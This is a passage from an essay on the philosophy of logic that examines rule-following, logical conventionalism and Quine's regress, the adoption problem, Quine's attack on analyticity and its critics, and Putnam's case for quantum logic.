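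As Wright explains, Kripke's sceptic allows you perfect recall of everything you have ever done and thought. If there were a fact about what you meant, you could find it there. You cannot, so the sceptic concludes that there was no such fact. The same reasoning applies to what you mean now and to what everybody else means. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts this conclusion but thinks that we can still talk about rules. When we say that the rules of addition require 42 for 29 + 13, we are stating a condition that people must satisfy for us to count them as able to add, not reporting a fact.

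Wittgenstein's conclusion seems to follow quickly if there are no facts about what our concepts require, since a proof then cannot discover any. Wright thinks this argument goes much too far, because it would undermine every factual claim, not just those established by mathematical proof. Whether "the cat is on the mat" is true depends on what the sentence means as well as on where the cat is, so if there is no fact about what it means, there is no fact about whether it is true.

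It also undermines the positive half of Wittgenstein's account. He thought that a proof extends our existing rules, as a builder adds new roads to a network. But a proof can extend the old rules only if following them differs from changing them, and there is no such difference if nothing counts as following them.

Wright prefers a more modest interpretation of what Wittgenstein wrote about rules. On this reading, there are facts about what a rule requires, but they depend partly on the judgments that competent people make as they apply it, so the rule does not settle every step in advance. This fits Wittgenstein's strange remark that "the further expansion of an irrational number is a further expansion of mathematics". He was discussing whether seven 7s in a row occur anywhere in the decimal expansion of π. He wrote that it looks as if the answer must already exist, but that people have yet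 to invent the grounds for it.

Computers have since found such runs. Most of us want to say that the runs were always there, because the rule for calculating π fixes every digit. Penco reports that Dummett thought the opposite view depends on a hidden assumption, that there is nothing more to a statement's being true than our acknowledging it as true. Without that assumption, even if nothing outside our practice shows us which application of a rule is correct, it does not follow that no particular application *would* have been correct. Someone who doesn't already accept the assumption therefore has no reason to deny that the seven 7s were there before anyone calculated them.

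Even the modest interpretation applies beyond mathematics. If our judgments help to fix what the rule for π requires at a new decimal place, they also help to fix whether the word "tiger" applies to a new animal that a zoologist meets. Every discovery would then be partly our own work in the same sense. The modest interpretation therefore cannot support the contrast Wittgenstein meant to draw between proving a theorem and discovering something.

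## Whether logical truth can rest on convention

On Dummett's reading, Wittgenstein thinks we make a new decision at every proof. According to an earlier and much more popular kind of conventionalism, we decide only on a few basic rules for words like "not", "if" and "all", and every other logical truth follows from those rules. Warren writes in *Logical Conventionalism* that this was once the consensus among philosophers who took science seriously. It has since lost so much support that Topey (2019), in *Linguistic convention and worldly fact*, calls it "a distinctly minority position". Büttner and Glock (2024), in *Logic and conventions*, think it is too early to call it refuted.

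### What conventions were supposed to explain

Rudolf Carnap, a leading member of the Vienna Circle of philosophers and scientists, wrote in 1928 that logic consists solely of conventions for using symbols and of tautologies based on those conventions. A. J. Ayer introduced the Circle's ideas to Britain in *Language, Truth and Logic*. *Language, Necessity and Convention* (Nyseth, 2017) quotes his claim that analytic statements "simply record our determination to use words in a certain fashion".

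The sentence "It is raining or it is not raining" will not help you decide whether to take an umbrella. On Ayer's view, this is because the way we use "or" and "not" makes the sentence true in any weather. Someone who denied it would be using one of the words differently from the rest of us, rather than noticing some unusual kind of weather.

This view appealed strongly to empiricists, who think that all our knowledge of the world comes from experience. We seem to know that the sentence about rain is true, everywhere and always, without looking out of the window. If the sentence says nothing about the world, empiricists can accept this without supposing that we have a special faculty of insight. We know that it is true because we know our own language, and it cannot be false because under our rules no situation counts as one in which it is false. Conventionalists can also answer Field, who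 asked how our beliefs could match the mathematical facts so well. For logic, at least, the match is no coincidence if the rules we reason by make the logical truths true.

On Warren's version of the view, our linguistic conventions fully explain why the sentence about rain is true. They only partly explain why "Snow is white" is true, because the colour of snow also matters. The view is easy to misstate, and Warren notes that some early conventionalists did so. If the sentence about rain described how English speakers use "or", a survey could refute it. If it were a rule, like "Keep off the grass", it could not be true.

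Carnap concluded that we are free to choose our logic, and he called this the principle of tolerance. In his view, an intuitionist who uses "not" by different rules is not making a mistake, and the only sensible question is which language works better for a given purpose.

### Achilles and the Tortoise

The best-known difficulty for this view comes from a comic dialogue that is older than the view itself. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles tries to make the Tortoise accept a simple inference from Euclid:

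- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B, but does not yet accept that Z must be true if they are. Achilles asks for this to be granted too, and writes it in his notebook:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

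The Tortoise happily grants C and still does not accept Z. Achilles protests that anyone who accepts A, B and C has to accept Z. The Tortoise is willing to grant that as well, once it is in the notebook:

- (D) If A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

Z still does not follow for the Tortoise, so Achilles has to add another line:

- (E) If A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true.

Some months later Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

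Achilles went wrong when he wrote down C, because inferring Z from A and B takes a rule of inference, not another premise. The proof that 91 has a prime factor below 10 had five lines, and modus ponens was not one of them. If we had added it as a sixth line, we would have needed another rule to infer anything from the six. Proops, in *The Tractatus on Inference and Entailment*, describes how Russell and Whitehead warned in *Principia Mathematica* that treating a rule as a premise would lead to ever more premises and no inference. They put the rule in square brackets to keep it separate from the premises.

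The story shows that accepting a sentence about what follows is different from inferring anything. So anyone who thinks that logic comes from sentences we have agreed to accept still has to explain where inference comes from. The story gives us no reason to doubt that Z follows from A and B.

### Quine's regress

Quine (1936), in *Truth by Convention*, used Carroll's point against conventionalism, but only after making a serious attempt to get the view to work.

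Defining words is not enough to make logic true by convention, because a definition only lets us restate truths we already have. For example, if "kilometre" means a thousand metres, we can rewrite "Everest is more than 8,000 metres high" as "Everest is more than 8 kilometres high". Quine therefore considered a more powerful kind of convention, in which we pretend that "if" and "not" are meaningless marks, then give them meaning by declaring that certain sentences containing them are true.

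If there were only a few dozen logical truths, we could declare them true one at a time. But there are infinitely many, so the declarations have to be general. Quine gives three conventions for "if" (written →) and "not" (written ¬), which we can call chaining, negation and detachment:

- Chaining: every sentence of the form $(A \to B) \to ((B \to C) \to (A \to C))$ is true.
- Negation: every sentence of the form $A \to (\neg A \to B)$ or $(\neg A \to A) \to A$ is true.
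- Detachment: if $A$ is true and $A \to B$ is true, then $B$ is true.

These produce every truth that depends only on "if" and "not". Quine's example is "If time is money then time is money". With $T$ for "time is money", the derivation is:

1. $T \to (\neg T \to T)$ (negation)
2. $(\neg T \to T) \to T$ (negation)
3. $[T \to (\neg T \to T)] \to ([(\neg T \to T) \to T] \to (T \to T))$ (chaining)
4. $[(\neg T \to T) \to T] \to (T \to T)$ (detachment, from 1 and 3)
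5. $T \to T$ (detachment, from 2 and 4)

This is a lot of work for a triviality, but so far conventionalism seems to be doing well. The trouble is in line 4. The detachment convention does not mention line 4 or any other particular sentence, so we have to work out what it implies in this case:

- (a) For any sentences $A$ and $B$, if $A$ and $A \to B$ are true, then $B$ is true.
- (b) So if lines 1 and 3 are true, line 4 is true.
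- (c) Lines 1 and 3 are true.
- (d) So line 4 is true.

We get (d) from (b) and (c) by modus ponens. If modus ponens is correct only because of the detachment convention, we have to apply that convention to (b) and (c). Applying it requires another step of modus ponens, which requires another application of the convention, and so on without end. The step from (a) to (b) raises a similar problem, since it moves from a claim about all sentences to a claim about three of them. As Quine says, "logic is needed for inferring logic from the conventions". The conventions also contain the words "if" and "every", so nobody could understand them without already knowing some of what they are meant to establish.

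In a less famous part of the paper, Quine asks what is special about logic. We could also declare "Nothing is later than itself" true, to give "later" part of its meaning. We could then declare much of physics true by convention, provided that we changed the conventions when observations went against them. So our ability to make logic true by convention does not distinguish it from physics. The difference Quine found was that we are far less willing to give up logic. Frost-Arnold (2011) does not regard the paper as a radical break with Carnap, and Quine did not make his full attack on analyticity until "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" in 1951.

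### Telling someone how to infer

In 1974 Saul Kripke turned the regress into a puzzle about a man who does not see that general statements apply to particular cases. The man believes that all ravens are black, and he knows that there is a raven in a dark room, but he has no idea what colour it is. Suppose you tell him that every universal statement implies each of its instances, and he believes you. He also agrees that "All ravens are black" is a universal statement and that "This raven is black" is one of its instances. He is still not sure he has to accept that the first implies the second, because the principle you told him is itself a universal statement, and he does not know how to apply those.

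Romina Padró, who now publishes as Romina Birman, named this the adoption problem. She defines adopting a rule as beginning to reason by it because you have accepted it. *Change of Logic and the Adoption Problem* (Lixandru 2025) quotes her claim that nobody can adopt certain basic logical principles. People who already reason by these principles have no need to adopt them, and people who don't cannot use them when told about them. Kripke was mainly attacking the idea that we could replace our logic for empirical reasons, but the problem also bears on Carnap's principle of tolerance, because we can hardly choose our first logic if we need logic to act on the choice.

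The problem affects only some logical rules. Cohnitz and Nicolai (2021) imagine somebody who has never inferred "Something is white" from "This piece of paper is white". We tell her that if a particular thing has a property, then something has it. She applies this to the paper and draws the conclusion. She needs modus ponens and the ability to apply a general pattern to a case, but not the rule she is learning. So Carnap could be right that we are free to adopt many logical rules, even if we are not free to adopt a small core of them.

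Even for the core, the puzzle assumes that following a rule involves inferring from a statement of the rule what one may do. Boghossian and Wright (2024), in *Kripke, Quine, the ‘Adoption Problem’ and the Empirical Conception of Logic*, illustrate this with castling in chess. A player checks that the conditions for castling are met, such as that neither the king nor the rook has moved, and then infers from the rule that she may castle. If we followed modus ponens in this way, we would need modus ponens every time we used it. But we might follow some rules without inferring anything from a statement of them.

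Lixandru thinks instead that the man in Kripke's story never understood what we told him. Someone who cannot get from "Everything is black" to "That tower is black" lacks the concept *all*, so a rule stated using that concept does not help him. Children learn about numbers by counting, not by hearing axioms. Following the logician Jaakko Hintikka, Lixandru suggests that people could learn "all" through games of seeking and finding. For example, one child says that all the cups are empty and another looks for a full one.

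This is a sensible account of what has gone wrong, but it does not help Carnap much. If people do not understand "all" until they can reason with it, they could not have chosen beforehand how to reason with it.

### Conventions that nobody states

Perhaps we follow the conventions of logic without being able to state them, just as English-speaking children say "big red ball" and not "red big ball" though hardly any of them could tell you the rule. Quine considered this possibility and admitted that it fits what we do, since people reason first and write logic books afterwards. But he worried that the word "convention" would then no longer explain anything and would become "an idle label". When people agree that "Cambridge" will mean the English city unless they say otherwise, we can see what the agreement contributes. Where nobody ever agreed to anything, it is unclear what calling the truths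 of logic conventional adds to saying that everyone firmly accepts them.

Jared Warren's *Shadows of Syntax* (2020) defends a conventionalist theory of logic and mathematics against this charge. In *Warren's Conventionalism*, Sider compares the conventions to rules of grammar. They are implicit in how a community speaks, and speakers conform to them by having complicated dispositions to accept some transitions between sentences and reject others.

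According to Warren, these dispositions explain what logical words mean. If speakers are willing to infer "A and B" from A together with B, and to infer each of A and B from "A and B", that is enough to give "and" its meaning. It is also enough to make the rules valid, because a word cannot have a meaning that conflicts with the basic rules for using it. Speakers can follow these conventions without first deducing anything from them, so Quine's regress does not start.

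That seems to be a good answer to the regress, but it is less clear that it answers the worry about idle labels. We are as sure that there are trees as we are that if there are trees, there are trees. Warren can say that someone who denied the first claim would be badly wrong about the world, whereas someone who sincerely denied the second would mean something different by "if". This distinguishes logic from firm belief as long as we can tell a change of meaning from a change of belief, an assumption that Quine's "Two Dogmas" attacks.

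Warren's theory also has to deal with "tonk", a word that the logician Arthur Prior invented in 1960. Its rules allow us to infer "A tonk B" from A, and to infer B from "A tonk B". From "2 + 2 = 4" we can therefore infer "2 + 2 = 4 tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that we can infer that the moon is made of cheese. Most philosophers who think that rules give logical words their meaning have concluded that only some rules can do this. Warren adds no such restriction, and accepts that if a community really followed the rules for "tonk", the rules would be valid in its language. Every sentence of that language would then be trivially true, and nobody could use the language to convey information. This position is consistent, but it makes validity much easier to achieve than most people had supposed.

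Hattiangadi (2023), in *Logical Conventionalism and the Adoption Problem*, argues that we cannot adopt general logical principles even implicitly, so the validity of our inferences cannot depend on our having adopted them. Boghossian and Wright find it hard to see a philosophical problem with a community simply slipping into a way of inferring. But conventionalism requires the community to have slipped into following a fully general rule, and its members have made only finitely many inferences. The sceptic who asked whether you meant plus or quus could also ask whether your "all" has always had an exception for cases nobody has considered. Warren thinks we can explain rule-following in scientifically respectable terms. If we cannot, that is a problem for implicit conventions, but also for every other account on which words have definite meanings.

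The hardest problem for Warren concerns what follows from the basic rules. The inference from "A and B" to "B and A" is not one of the two basic rules for "and", but we can derive it by using them to take "A and B" apart and then join the parts in the other order. According to Dummett's version of the regress, the connection between the basic rules and this further one is a logical fact that no convention created. Warren answers that there is only one practice here, because people who are disposed to follow the basic rules are thereby following the further one indirectly.

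This is plausible when the derivation has two or three steps, but less so for a theorem whose shortest proof has a million lines, since no speaker is disposed to accept the theorem until somebody finds the proof. What follows from the rules does not seem to depend on whether anyone has derived it. We may have made the rules, but this does not explain why one statement follows from them and another does not.

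Golan, in *An Argument from Proof Theory against Implicit Conventionalism*, raises a related problem about rules that cannot be derived. For example, suppose a system has the single axiom "0 is even" and the single rule that lets us go from "n is even" to "n + 2 is even". The reverse rule, from "n + 2 is even" to "n is even", will never take us from a theorem to a non-theorem, because the only way to prove "6 is even", for instance, is from "4 is even". But we cannot derive the reverse rule, since the system's own rule only leads to larger numbers. Logicians call such a rule admissible but not derivable.

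Nobody who uses the toy system follows the reverse rule, even indirectly. Golan argues that implicit conventionalism leaves open what to say about such rules. Warren replies that Golan's examples are not inference rules of the usual kind, and that conventionalists can explain validity by general features of language use as well as by derivability. In the toy case, the relevant feature would be that no possible derivation reaches 6 without passing through 4. This claim covers every derivation, including those nobody will ever write down, and it looks very much like the kind of fact that realists believe in.

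### If our conventions had been different

Conventions are contingent. We could have spoken differently, or there could have been no people to speak at all. Simon Blackburn and others have thought that this makes them a poor foundation for truths that could not have been false. A simple version of the objection is:

1. "If it is raining, it is raining" is true because of our conventions.
2. Our conventions could have been different.
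3. So it could have been false that if it is raining, it is raining.

The conclusion is absurd, but it does not follow from the premises, so its absurdity is no reason to reject the first one. Suppose that English speakers had used "if A, B" to mean what we mean by "A but not B". The *sentence* "If it is raining, it is raining" would then have meant that it was raining and not raining, and it would have been false. The weather would have been the same. Likewise, if we had used "eight" for the number six, the sentence "Spiders have eight legs" would have been false, but spiders would have had the same number of legs.

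Warren explains this by pointing out that we describe imagined situations in our own language, even when the people in them speak another one or there are no people. We therefore apply our own logic to every situation we describe. Yudkowsky gave a similar answer about the person with the damaged brain.

So the objection fails, but any realist could give this reply. Our conventions explain why "Spiders have eight legs" means what it does, and the anatomy of spiders explains why it is true. The realist thinks our conventions likewise explain what "If it is raining, it is raining" means, but not why it is true, because what it expresses would have held whatever conventions we had adopted. Many philosophers have pressed a version of this argument, which Warren calls the master argument against conventionalism. A true sentence expresses a fact, and it is hard to see how adopting rules for words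 could create a fact that is not about words.

Part of Warren's answer is that one thing can have explanations at different levels. If an exam asks why Harry Potter was invited to Hogwarts, "because J. K. Rowling wrote it that way" will get no marks, but in another sense it is the right explanation. Similarly, we can explain one logical truth by citing others when we are doing logic, and explain all of them by citing conventions when we are doing philosophy. The analogy shows that the two kinds of explanation can coexist. But realists deny that logic has an author as the Harry Potter books do, and the analogy does not show that they are wrong.

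Warren also answers that there are no logical facts of the kind the argument requires. The sentence about spiders is true only if spiders are a certain way, but the sentence about rain is true however things are. Ayer held more or less the same view, and it is the most convincing form of conventionalism. A realist can agree that the sentence about rain rules nothing out and still insist that it would have been true even without us. The two sides then accept the same logical truths and agree that none of them could have been false. They disagree about whether a truth that rules nothing out needs anything beyond our use of words to explain it.

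## Quine's attack on analyticity and the revision of logic

Realists and conventionalists both assume that we can ask how much of a sentence's truth comes from our use of words and how much from the world. Quine (1951) argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that this makes no sense for single sentences. He said that nobody had managed to draw the line between analytic sentences and the rest, and called the belief that there is one "a metaphysical article of faith". Examples like "Brutus killed Caesar" make the belief attractive. That sentence would be false if Brutus had stayed at home on the Ides of March, but also if "killed" had meant "fathered". This seems to suggest that the truth of any sentence has a linguistic part and a factual part, and that in analytic sentences the factual part is empty.

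### The circle

"No unmarried man is married" stays true however we reinterpret "man" and "married", as long as "no" and "un-" keep their meanings. "No bachelor is married" would be false if "bachelor" meant "dentist". This second sentence is supposed to be analytic because replacing "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man" turns it into the first, but that explanation works only if we can explain what makes two expressions synonyms.

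Dictionaries do not explain synonymy, because lexicographers report that people already use two expressions alike, and we want to know what it means to use them alike. Quine made an exception only for new abbreviations, which are synonymous with the longer expressions because somebody introduced them to be.

A more promising idea is that two expressions are synonyms if swapping one for the other never turns a true sentence into a false one. But suppose that every creature with a heart also has a kidney, and the other way round. In a language that only describes how things are, we could swap "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" wherever we liked, though they obviously differ in meaning. The test works only if the language contains a word like "necessarily". "Necessarily, every creature with a heart has a heart" is true, but it becomes false if we replace the second "heart"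 with "kidney". We now have three explanations:

- A sentence is analytic if swapping synonyms turns it into a logical truth.
- Two expressions are synonyms if we can swap them everywhere, even after "necessarily", without making a truth false.
- "Necessarily" gives a true sentence only when we attach it to an analytic one.

Each is reasonable, but together they explain analyticity by analyticity. Quine said that the argument had the form of "a closed curve in space".

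Carnap hoped to explain analyticity better by using artificial languages, whose inventor can list the rules of meaning. Quine objected that we can learn from such a list which sentences the inventor calls analytic, but not what "analytic" means.

In this part of the paper, as Boghossian (1996) points out in *Analyticity Reconsidered*, Quine took the notion of a logical truth for granted. He questioned only the analyticity of sentences such as "No bachelor is married", which become logical truths when synonyms are substituted. Someone could accept his whole circularity argument and still think that "It is raining or it is not raining" is immune to evidence. Quine argues against that belief later in the paper.

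### Sentences that face experience together

Many empiricists held that the meaning of a sentence consists in the experiences that would confirm it or count against it. If every sentence had its own set of such experiences, we could define synonymy and analyticity without circularity. Two sentences would be synonymous if they had the same set, and a sentence would be analytic if every experience confirmed it. Quine replied that individual sentences do not have such sets.

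Two cases from astronomy illustrate Quine's point. In the 1840s Uranus was not where Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course, and found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein eventually explained Mercury's orbit by replacing Newton's theory. In both cases the observations showed that something in a large body of beliefs was wrong, but not which belief.

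The physicist Pierre Duhem had already argued that experiments in physics test groups of hypotheses, never one alone, and Quine extended this to everything we believe. In his view, we can keep any sentence if we change enough of the others. Someone who sees an empty field where Elm Street should be can go on believing in its brick houses by deciding that the field is a hallucination. We could also give up any sentence, including the laws of logic that we use to get from a theory to a prediction. Quine mentioned a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by giving up the law of excluded middle ("A or not A"), and asked how this differed in principle from the change from Newton to Einstein. We rarely revise logic, he thought, because doing so would disturb nearly everything else we believe.

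On this view logic has no special standing, because we accept it for the same kind of reasons that we accept physics. This does not make logic a matter of taste. Someone could also keep believing that the Earth is flat, but only by adopting a very complicated theory that predicts badly. Quine compared physical objects to Homer's gods, since people introduced both to make sense of experience, but he thought it a scientific error to believe in the gods and not in the objects. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine*, he held that we identify reality "within science itself, and not in some prior philosophy". He therefore had no standpoint outside science from which to say that the laws of logic, although part of our best theory, are not really true.

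On Quine's view, logic is therefore about as mind-independent as physics. It is less clear that only one side in a disagreement about logic can be right, because he also thought that experience leaves us a lot of freedom in choosing a theory, so two equally good total theories might contain different logics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analytic/Synthetic Distinction* (2003, revised June 2026) objects that Quine gave no argument for extending Duhem's point to logic and mathematics. Scientists have hardly ever revised mathematics because of an observation. General relativity is the usual example of such a revision, but mathematicians had worked out non-Euclidean geometries in the previous century, and Einstein argued only that one of them fitted physical space better than Euclid's geometry, whose theorems still follow from its axioms.

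The encyclopedia also objects to Quine's suggestion that sentences seem analytic because giving them up would be so disruptive. "There have been black dogs" is extremely hard to give up, but nobody thinks it is true by definition. "A fortnight is two weeks" seems true by definition, but we could easily change it.

### A distinction that people can use but not define

In the best-known reply to Quine, *In Defense of a Dogma*, Grice and Strawson (1956) observed that people who learn to use "analytic" and "synthetic" largely agree about which sentences are which, even for sentences they have never met before. If they had memorised a list of examples, they could not classify new ones. So they must be responding to some difference, whether or not anyone can define it.

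They also thought Quine's standard for a definition was unreasonable. He wanted a strict definition of "analytic" that used no word from the same family, but we probably could not define "morally wrong" without words like "blameworthy", and few people conclude that "morally wrong" is meaningless. Rejecting synonymy also seems to require rejecting meaning, because if it makes sense to ask what a sentence means, we can ask whether two sentences would get the same answer. Quine later accepted something close to this, arguing that there is often no fact about which of two translations is correct.

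Grice and Strawson then explained logical impossibility with two examples instead of a definition. If someone said that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, a difficult piece of logic, we would not believe it, but we would have to accept it if the child explained the theory and answered questions about it. If he said instead that the child is an adult, and insisted that this was literally true and that the child was not a freak of growth, we would no longer know what he was claiming, and nothing he could show us would make us say that he had been right. The difference between disbelieving someone and not understanding him is familiar, and it does not belong to Quine's circle.

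This is a good answer to the charge that "analytic" is meaningless, but it can mislead as a test. Many people can't make sense of curved space when they first hear of it, because they don't know enough physics. A follower of Quine can say that we react the same way to "the child is an adult", and that we call it impossible because we are too sure of the opposite to imagine giving it up.

The argument from new cases has a similar weakness. Pigden objects in *Two Dogmatists* that agreement in applying a distinction does not show that the distinction rests on a real difference. Astrologers agree about which new acquaintances are Scorpios. This shows that they are tracking dates of birth, but not that Scorpios have the character astrologers give them. Grice and Strawson saw this possibility and replied that it would take a good deal of argument to show that philosophers are under such an illusion,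 which seems fair. But their argument can establish at most that analytic sentences have something in common, and conventionalists needed that common feature to be truth by meaning alone.

### Justified by understanding

Boghossian thinks philosophers have used "analytic" for two different ideas, and that Quine was right about only one of them. A sentence might be analytic because its meaning alone makes it true, or because understanding it is enough to justify believing it.

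Boghossian rejects the idea that meaning makes sentences true, for much the same reason that realists reject conventionalism. He argues that either snow was white or it wasn't, even before anyone had words to say so.

The idea about justification does not depend on this. It may be that logical truths hold whatever we say, and that we can know some of them just by understanding the words. Boghossian, like Warren, thinks that we give logical words their meaning by treating certain inferences as valid. For "if", the reasoning goes roughly like this:

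1. If "if" means what it does, then modus ponens is valid, because "if" means whatever makes modus ponens valid.
2. "If" means what it does.
3. So modus ponens is valid.

The step from 1 and 2 to 3 is itself an instance of modus ponens, so the argument is circular. Michael Dummett thought such an argument could still help someone who already trusts the rule understand why it is trustworthy, though it would not persuade anyone who doubted it. In later work, Boghossian distinguishes another way that meaning could justify our use of the rule. Reasoning by modus ponens may be part of having the concept *if*, so that we are entitled to do it without first going through an argument.

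Timothy Williamson has objected that experts sometimes reject the inferences that understanding supposedly requires. In 1985 the logician Vann McGee published an apparent counterexample to modus ponens. Shortly before the 1980 American election, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. It was reasonable to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan did not win, Anderson would. But it was not reasonable to believe that if Reagan did not win, Anderson would, because Carter was much more likely to win than Anderson.

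Most logicians think that something other than modus ponens is at fault here. Even if they are right, it would be odd to say that McGee does not understand the word "if". Boghossian can reply that McGee still reasons by modus ponens in ordinary cases, and that this is enough for having the concept. But then someone can have the concept without accepting the rule in every case, which makes it harder to see how having the concept could justify the general rule.

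### Putnam and the distributive law

Hilary Putnam gave Quine's idea its most serious test in a 1968 paper, where he argued that quantum mechanics gives us reason to drop the distributive law. This law allows the step from "A and (B or C)" to "(A and B) or (A and C)", which Maddy also thinks fails for subatomic particles. In *Is logic empirical?*, Bacciagaluppi (2013) finds three claims in Putnam's writings: that quantum mechanics supports a new logic, much as general relativity supported a new geometry; that this logic is the true one for every subject, not just a useful tool for physicists; and that adopting it removes the paradoxes of quantum mechanics.

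The failure of the law is fairly easy to see with electron spin, a property that always comes out as up or down when measured along a vertical axis, and as left or right when measured along a horizontal one. For our purposes, we can represent an electron's state as an arrow on a sheet of paper and each result as a line through the centre. These lines are not directions in space. "Up" is the north–south line, "down" is the east–west line, and "right" is the diagonal between them. A statement is true if the arrow lies along its line.

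In quantum logic, "A and B" corresponds to whatever the two lines share, and "A or B" to every arrow we can make by adding an arrow on one line to an arrow on the other. Now suppose that the arrow lies along the diagonal:

- "Right" is true.
- "Up or down" is true, because we can make any arrow on the sheet by adding a north–south arrow to an east–west one.
- So "right and (up or down)" is true.
- "Right and up" is false, because the two lines share only the centre point, and so is "right and down".
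- "(Right and up) or (right and down)" is false as well, since adding nothing to nothing gives nothing.

Putnam meant quantum logic to explain, among other things, the two-slit experiment. When physicists fire electrons at a barrier with two slits, the electrons build up a pattern of light and dark bands on a screen behind it, even if they go through one at a time. Suppose that 4% of the electrons land in a certain patch when only the left slit is open, and 4% when only the right one is. Putnam thought that classical logic then predicts 4% with both open, because each electron goes through one slit or the other. In fact, the patch may be in a dark band and get almost none. Putnam traced the error to the distributive law, which takes us from "it went through the left or the right slit, and hit the patch" to "it went through the left slit and hit the patch, or it went through the right slit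 and hit the patch".

Maudlin (2018), in *The Labyrinth of Quantum Theory*, shows that the argument fails. The two figures of 4% apply when one slit is closed, and logic alone does not imply that an electron going through the left slit will behave the same way when the right one is open. An old theory due to Louis de Broglie and David Bohm explains the bands using ordinary logic. On this theory, each electron goes through one slit while a wave that guides it goes through both. Quantum logic did not supply a better prediction of its own, whereas Einstein's theory gave the right orbit for Mercury.

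Putnam also meant the new logic to resolve the paradox of Schrödinger's cat. The equations of quantum mechanics, applied to a cat whose life depends on a single atom, can lead to a state in which the cat is apparently neither definitely alive nor definitely dead. In quantum logic "the cat is alive or dead" is true of this state, and Putnam concluded that the cat must be one or the other. This does not follow, because in quantum logic an "or" sentence can be true when neither of its parts is, just as "up or down" was true of our electron although neither "up" nor "down" was. Bacciagaluppi reports an almost universal consensus, which Putnam came to share, that quantum logic does not remove the paradoxes.

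Putnam's other claims could still be true despite this. Almost everyone agrees that the new "or" is useful for describing measurements, but logic has changed only if the new "or" replaces the old one, and we can use both. Maudlin points out that we could then say our electron is up *or* down in the new sense but not in the old.

Bacciagaluppi makes the best case for replacing classical logic with quantum logic. No quantum measurement tests for "up or down" in the classical sense, so if only testable properties are real, the classical "or" has nothing to express. But we would then have to explain why it works so well for cats and tables. Whether we can depends on how we interpret quantum mechanics. On de Broglie and Bohm's theory, quantum logic merely exists alongside classical logic. On the many-worlds interpretation, in which every possible result of a measurement occurs in some branch of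 reality, Bacciagaluppi thinks one can argue that the classical connectives emerge from the quantum ones. Even so, *Quantum logic and meaning* raises the good question of why quantum logic, if it is the one true logic, does not seem to apply to sets or whole numbers.

### Changing the subject

The problem with the two senses of "or" is an instance of a general worry that Quine himself later raised. In *Philosophy of Logic* (1970), he argued that if someone accepted some sentences of the form "A and not A", we would have excellent reason to think that this person was not using "not" as we do. He concluded that when such a logician tries to deny a classical law, "he only changes the subject".

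This is surprising after "Two Dogmas", because it seems to need the distinction between changing one's mind and changing one's meaning. Grice and Strawson had used that distinction against Quine. They granted that we might give up any form of words, but said we sometimes do so by admitting it was false and sometimes by dropping a concept. If we can give up "A or not A" only in the second way, it can be both revisable and analytic.

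Quine's later position is less inconsistent than it looks. He advised translators to avoid translations that make people deny what is obvious, and this advice does not require facts about meaning. He also continued to hold that logic is open to revision. A physicist who changes the subject by giving up the old "or" altogether has still given something up, and may have good reasons for it.

It is often unclear whether the meaning has changed. Bacciagaluppi mentions a definition of "or" that fits both logics, on which "A or B" is the strongest statement that follows both from A and from B. By that definition, Putnam's "or" is the old one, and physicists discovered something unexpected about it. But if "or" means that at least one side is true, Putnam changed its meaning. Before quantum mechanics, the two definitions had always agreed, so nobody had needed to choose between them. Perhaps there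 is no fact about which of them gave the meaning. The Quine of 1951 would have expected this, and Grice and Strawson allowed that there might be such cases in science.

This worry affects the status of proofs because, if rejecting a classical law always changes what its logical words mean, no discovery can show that the law, as we meant it, was false. We could find only that it had become useless.

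### Logic as one science among others

Several philosophers now defend a version of Quine's view without relying on quantum mechanics. Williamson thinks we should choose a logic as scientists choose a theory, by asking which is simplest and strongest and best fits what we know. The test case is usually the liar paradox. "This sentence is false" seems to be false if it is true, and true if it is false. Some logicians avoid the contradiction by weakening logic, for instance by giving up excluded middle. Williamson prefers to keep classical logic and restrict our principles about truth, because mathematics and the sciences depend on classical reasoning, and weakening it everywhere would sacrifice a lot to solve one puzzle.

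In a 2017 paper, Ole Hjortland accepted this method but rejected the result. Mathematicians routinely use excluded middle, but they apply it to numbers and sets, not to liar sentences such as "This sentence is false." Their success supports the law for mathematics, and a logician can accept it there while rejecting it for liar sentences. Williamson can answer that a law with exceptions is a worse theory than one without them, and scientists have similar disputes. Gillian Russell has likewise argued that we justify the basic laws of logic together, as parts of a whole theory.

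Such theories need data, and Hjortland and Ben Martin have suggested that a logical theory predicts which steps in informal proofs competent mathematicians will accept. This makes logic testable, but Frege would have asked why accepting a step shows that it is valid. Hjortland and Martin can reply that mathematicians judge proofs reliably, as trained observers identify birds reliably, but Field wanted an explanation of that reliability. Ulf Hlobil (2021) objects that the two sides in a dispute about logic often disagree about what the data are, because people with different ideas of what logic is for will want it to explain different things.

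An older difficulty is that we cannot weigh evidence without reasoning. To find the drawbacks of a proposed logic, we have to work out its consequences, and these may depend on which logic we use to derive them. Putnam used classical reasoning to argue for quantum logic. *Quantum logic and logical schizophrenia*, the abstract of a talk, defends him, arguing that a believer in quantum logic can use classical reasoning in familiar cases, including when reasoning about which logic is true. Intuitionists do something similar when they accept "A or not A" wherever a finite check would settle A.

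People who disagree about logic usually have enough in common to argue, but this gives them no way to test what they have in common. Lewis Carroll's tortoise is a problem for Quine too. Quine described the laws of logic as sentences in the system like any others. But no collection of sentences, however large, yields a prediction until somebody infers one from it. Perhaps Quine was right that we could give up any *sentence*, but we cannot give up all our ways of inferring at once and still have reasons for what we do next.

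The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the point that a belief can be justifiable without experience and still be one that we would revise because of experience. Suppose that you prove a theorem and then lose confidence because three good mathematicians tell you it is false. Their testimony is evidence from experience and a reasonable ground for doubt, but your original justification was the proof, not an observation. Quine's examples of revision therefore do not show that logic rests on the same kind of evidence as physics.

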